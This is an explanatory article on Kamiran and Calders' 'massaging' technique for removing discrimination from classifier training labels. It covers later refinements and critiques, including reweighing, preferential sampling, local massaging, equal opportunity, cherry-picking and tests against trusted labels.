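Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 40 in each group are qualified. A prejudiced employer hires all 40 qualified men, 10 unqualified men and only 30 of the qualified women. Now compare three classifiers:

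| Classifier | Agreement with the record | Correct decisions | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the employer | 100% | 90% | 20 points |
| Accepts exactly the qualified people | 90% | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects 10 of the qualified men the employer hired and accepts 10 unqualified women | 90% | 80% | 0 |

The second and third classifiers get identical results in the kind of test Kamiran and Calders used, but one makes no mistakes and the other makes 40. Massaging aims to produce the classifier that makes no mistakes. Whether it does depends on whether the ranker puts the wrongly rejected women at the top of its list, which can't be determined from a small loss of measured accuracy.

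Wrong labels in the test data do not distort the reductions in discrimination that Kamiran and Calders measured, because the discrimination score depends only on the predictions and on who belongs to which group. An unrepresentative sample could still make the reductions misleading. Wrong labels can distort other measures of fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* gives the example of COMPAS, a set of American criminal records in which the label for reoffending actually records whether someone was arrested again. If the police arrest one group more readily, a classifier may appear to identify reoffenders equally well in both groups when it does not.

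Kamiran and Calders object that any correction would need a theory of which labels are wrong. They also argue that the labels may be right, and that the sensitive attribute may stand in for information missing from the data. In that case, maximising accuracy is clearly the right aim. This argument fits their datasets fairly well. German Credit records whether people paid on time, Census Income records what they said they earned, and the Dutch census records what work they did. If a woman earned $40,000 in 1994, her label is correct even if her employer underpaid her.

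None of these datasets contains an employer's choice between candidates or a bank's decision to refuse a loan, so the experiments do not test the situation that motivates the method, in which the labels are prejudiced judgements. They show that massaging can bring two groups' predicted rates closer together while only modestly reducing agreement with the recorded labels, but not that it recovers the decisions an unprejudiced employer would have made.

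Testing that would require data with known unprejudiced labels. Researchers can create such data by adding discrimination to labels they trust, as Lipton and colleagues did with university admissions. They can also simulate the whole process, which *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* mentions as an alternative to the standard datasets. Kamiran and Calders' objection then applies in a new form. Massaging changes borderline labels first, so it will look better if researchers add prejudice only to borderline cases than if they spread it evenly over all qualified women. A convincing test would have to try both ways of adding prejudice.

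## How later research used and revised the method

### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders call massaging "rather intrusive" because it gives some people a label that contradicts what happened to them. Their December 2009 workshop paper with Pechenizkiy introduced reweighing, which balances the two groups without changing any label. Each record gets a weight, and a mistake on a record with weight 2 counts twice as much in training as a mistake on a record with weight 1.

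The weight compares how often a combination of group and label would occur if the two were unrelated with how often it does occur:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / (share of people with both)

Half of the ten job applicants are women and 60% of all applicants have a positive label, so 30% would be successful women if sex made no difference. Only 20% are, so each successful woman gets a weight of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. The same calculation gives the other weights:

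| Group and label | People | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, positive | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, negative | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, positive | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, negative | 1 | 2 | 2 |

After reweighing, three-fifths of each group by weight have a positive label, so the discrimination score is zero. Reweighing needs no ranker, and nobody has to choose between the two rejected women with identical records. It also raises the discrimination score for ethnicity less than massaging did. Counted by weight, that score rises from about 58 points to about 70, whereas massaging raised it to 100. It still rises because the one rejected man is non-native and has as much weight as the three rejected women combined.

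Recent studies have found drawbacks to reweighing. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) used simulated data to show that reweighing brings the loss in performance associated with demographic parity, even when people apply it to reduce differences in error rates. The loss is greatest for small groups with a high share of positive labels, and it barely shows in overall accuracy. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) ranked reweighing second for fairness in 9 of 16 tests on fixed datasets, but the gain in fairness was modest and the classifier performed worse than the baselines in every scenario.

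### Preferential sampling

For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the records instead, either at random within each group or, in preferential sampling, near the decision border.

Kamiran and Calders illustrate preferential sampling with 40 people, 20 in each group. Twelve people in the favoured group and eight in the deprived group have positive labels. If group and label were unrelated, each of the four combinations would contain ten people. The method therefore deletes the two lowest-ranked positive records in the favoured group and the two highest-ranked negative records in the deprived group. To fill the two combinations that are too small, it duplicates two borderline negative records in the favoured group and two borderline positive records in the deprived group.

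Preferential sampling deletes the records of the same four people whose labels massaging would reverse. Deleting a record assumes less than reversing its label, only that the record is a poor guide to future decisions. The resulting dataset contains no false labels, although it counts some people twice and leaves others out.

### Changing the learner

In 2010 Calders and Kamiran each worked on methods that build the constraint into the classifier. *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (Calders and Verwer, 2010) proposed three changes to naive Bayes. The first adjusts the model's probability of a positive decision. The second trains a separate model for each group and balances the two. The third adds a hidden variable that represents the label each person would have received without bias. Expectation maximisation fits this third model by alternately estimating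 the hidden labels and updating the model's probabilities to match them. Unlike massaging, the hidden-variable method requires assumptions about how bias affected the recorded labels.

*Discrimination aware decision tree learning* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2010) changed the rule for choosing a decision tree's questions. An ordinary algorithm picks the question that best separates positive from negative labels, while the revised one also takes discrimination into account. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes one version that divides a question's gain in accuracy by its effect on discrimination, and another that allows only questions that do not discriminate.

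They also relabeled the tree's leaves, the end points where everyone receives the same prediction. The algorithm repeatedly flips the leaf whose change removes the most discrimination per unit of accuracy lost. Leaf relabeling resembles massaging but works only for trees. It acts on the finished model, so it can measure how each change affects the tree's own predictions.

### Differences that have an explanation

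All these methods aim for equal rates of positive predictions across groups. Kamiran and Calders concede near the end of their journal article that this goal is often too strict. If more men than women have had several car accidents, an insurer may reasonably refuse more men.

In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011) argued that equalising men's and women's incomes can cause reverse discrimination. Women in the Census Income dataset work 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4, so equal incomes would favour women over men who work the same hours. The paper gives average incomes of $10,900 for women and $30,400 for men, which appears to be a mistake, since 10.9% of the women and 30.4% of the men earn more than $50,000. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, but hours are unlikely to explain most of the gap, because women work only 14% fewer hours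 and are little more than a third as likely to earn more than $50,000.

To separate the two parts of a gap, Žliobaitė and colleagues imagine a university with two programmes:

| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 120 (15%) | 50 (25%) | 70 (35%) | 360 (45%) |
| Accepted at a corrected rate | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) | 320 (40%) |

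The university accepts 41% of men and 19% of women, a gap of 22 points. Each programme favours men by 10 points, but most women also apply to the programme that is harder to enter. The corrected rate for a programme is the midpoint between its rates for men and women. At the corrected rates the university would accept 36% of men and 24% of women, so 12 points of the gap are explainable and the remaining 10 are what the authors call bad discrimination. In general,

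explainable difference = sum over programmes of (share of men applying there − share of women applying there) × corrected rate

The choice of the midpoint matters because using each programme's overall acceptance rate instead, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would make 15.6 points look explainable. But medicine's overall rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women who faced prejudice. A classifier that learned this rate would reproduce the redlining effect by penalising everyone who applied to medicine.

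Local massaging then removes only the unexplained part:

1. Split the records by the explanatory attribute, here the programme.
2. Calculate the corrected rate for each programme.
3. Train a ranker on each programme's records.
4. Within each programme, promote the highest-ranked rejected women and demote the lowest-ranked accepted men until both groups reach the corrected rate.
5. Train one classifier on all the altered records.

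The revised method promotes 40 women and demotes 10 men in medicine, and promotes 10 women and demotes 40 men in computer science, changing 100 labels in all. Ordinary massaging would change 220 labels and bring the acceptance rates of both men and women to 30%. If medicine stayed harder to enter, at least one programme would then have to accept women at a higher rate than men.

In tests with decision trees, ordinary massaging overshot in this way on Census Income when marital status, age or working hours was treated as an explanation. Local massaging reduced the unexplained gap there to nearly zero for almost every attribute, and accuracy fell by at most 5%. It did less well on the Dutch census. The 2011 paper says the local methods remove "exactly" the bad discrimination, but *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013)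 says "almost exclusively", which fits those results better.

Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley in 1973 had this structure. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but a comparison by department showed a small bias in favour of women, who had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

The weak point is choosing which attributes count as explanations. In Census Income, an attribute for family relationship explains much of the income gap between men and women, but two of its values, "husband" and "wife", reveal a person's sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice to the law or to experts, and they assume that past decisions contain no indirect discrimination. If a university had limited places in medicine because women wanted to study it, their formula would count the resulting gap in admissions as explained.

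### Comparing each person with similar people

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini's relabeling method, also from 2011, makes the comparison for individuals. For a rejected woman, it finds the women and the men in the records who are most similar to her and compares how often each group succeeded. Suppose two of the eight most similar women got the job and six of the eight most similar men did. If the difference is large enough to count as discrimination, the method changes her label to positive.

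Kamiran and Calders consider Luong and colleagues' method very close to massaging with a nearest-neighbour ranker. Luong and colleagues aim for consistent labels rather than equal rates, so their method could change more labels than massaging, or leave a gap between groups whose members differ in relevant ways.

The nearest-neighbour method answers the objection that massaging picks people to fill a quota, but its results depend on how similarity is measured. If the measure gives much weight to postal code, a woman's nearest neighbours may all have suffered the same redlining. Kamiran and Calders suggest giving more weight to attributes that clearly justify a decision, such as past accidents in car insurance. This would bring the method close to local massaging.

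### Equal rates or equal error rates

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro rejected demographic parity as a goal. A lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other. Parity can also rule out a perfect classifier. If 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women would repay a loan, accepting exactly those 80 people gives a discrimination score of 20 points.

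"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (2016) proposed a criterion called equal opportunity, which requires a classifier to accept the same share of qualified people in each group. A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires it to accept the same share of unqualified people in each group. A classifier that makes no errors meets both criteria.

Both tests require knowledge of who is qualified, and this is the best argument for demographic parity. The prejudiced employer from the previous section gave positive labels to 50 men, 10 of them unqualified, and to only 30 of the 40 qualified women. A classifier that copies the employer accepts everyone with a positive label, so it passes the test of equal opportunity. A classifier that accepts exactly the qualified people fails, because it accepts only 40 of the 50 men with positive labels but all 30 of the women with them. Demographic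 parity correctly fails the first classifier and passes the second.

The better goal therefore depends mainly on what the labels record. Equal opportunity suits labels that record facts, such as loan repayment, while parity suits labels that record prejudiced judgements about groups that there is reason to think are equally qualified.

### Calders' later view

In *Cherry on the Cake*, Favier and Calders (2024) argue against treating fairness purely as an optimisation problem. They object to models that cherry-pick, meaning models that can accept one person while rejecting another member of the same group who is more likely to deserve the positive label.

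In an example from Favier and Calders, a college must make its admissions equally precise for men and women, so that the same share of admitted students in each group succeeds. Precision is higher for women because the college has been stricter with them. The college could lower the threshold for women and admit many promising candidates. It could also equalise precision with fewer extra students by admitting a handful of women who are certain to drop out. Favier and Calders prove that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the mathematically optimal solution may require cherry-picking, even if nobody intends it.

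This result does not apply to demographic parity under some common ways of scoring a classifier, because the best classifier then uses a separate threshold for each group. But a classifier that is not allowed to use the sensitive attribute cannot apply separate thresholds. It may instead select on other traits, as Lipton and colleagues' simulated hiring program did when it selected for long hair.

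Calders seems to have changed his position on whether classifiers should use the sensitive attribute. In 2012 he and Kamiran wanted classifiers to predict without it, but in the college example, Favier and Calders call different thresholds for men and women the correct ethical solution. They also cite research that casts doubt on the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The 2012 article had proved this trade-off for accuracy measured against the recorded labels, but when researchers add bias to clean data, fair models can be better at predicting the clean labels.

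### Use in research and software

Hort and colleagues collected 341 publications on reducing bias in classifiers, 123 of which cover methods that alter the training data. They describe massaging as a popular approach to relabeling, but their table lists only 11 publications under relabeling, compared with 47 under sampling, a category that includes reweighing. Four of the 11 are by Kamiran, Calders and their co-authors.

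Reweighing has also been taken up more widely than massaging. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) describes it among the preprocessing methods for software developers, and *FairReweighing* (2025) adapts it to models that predict a number instead of a label. The Alan Turing Institute includes massaging in a catalogue of techniques, but only as a description, not a program. According to the entry, the method requires ground truth or expert knowledge to decide whether a label reflects discrimination. Relabelling the right people would require that information, but the algorithm runs without it.

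The names cause some confusion. The Alan Turing Institute credits *Classifying without discriminating* to Calders and Verwer and dates it to 2010. In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) compared 13 approaches to fair classification, including one they call Kam-Cal. Kam-Cal resamples the data by weight and changes no labels, so its results are not evidence about massaging.

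### A test against trusted labels

In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) tested massaging against labels they had reason to trust. Their own method describes the suspected bias as a short program, such as one stating that a loan officer rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants from poor neighbourhoods. A neural network predicts the unbiased label, the program converts it into a biased one, and training compares that biased label with the recorded one. The network can thus learn from biased data to make unbiased predictions.

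On synthetic data with known bias, massaging and the other corrective methods generally equalised the groups' rates, but they were less accurate on the unbiased labels than the new method. They also wrongly forced the gap to zero when the groups truly differed. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the researchers gave it the correct probability of bias. The comparison also models prejudice as equally likely for everyone with the same group and true label, whereas massaging is based on the assumption that the wrong labels lie near the decision border.

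A dataset of 856 students offers a more natural test. It records whether each student passed an exam. In 2023, Lenders and Calders had primed people to be biased against male students and asked them to predict the results from the students' profiles. The researchers trained the classifiers on these predictions and scored their output against the real exam results. The new method again predicted better than massaging, although here too it had an estimate of the bias. When scored against the prejudiced predictions instead, massaging and the other standard methods wrongly appeared to perform better.
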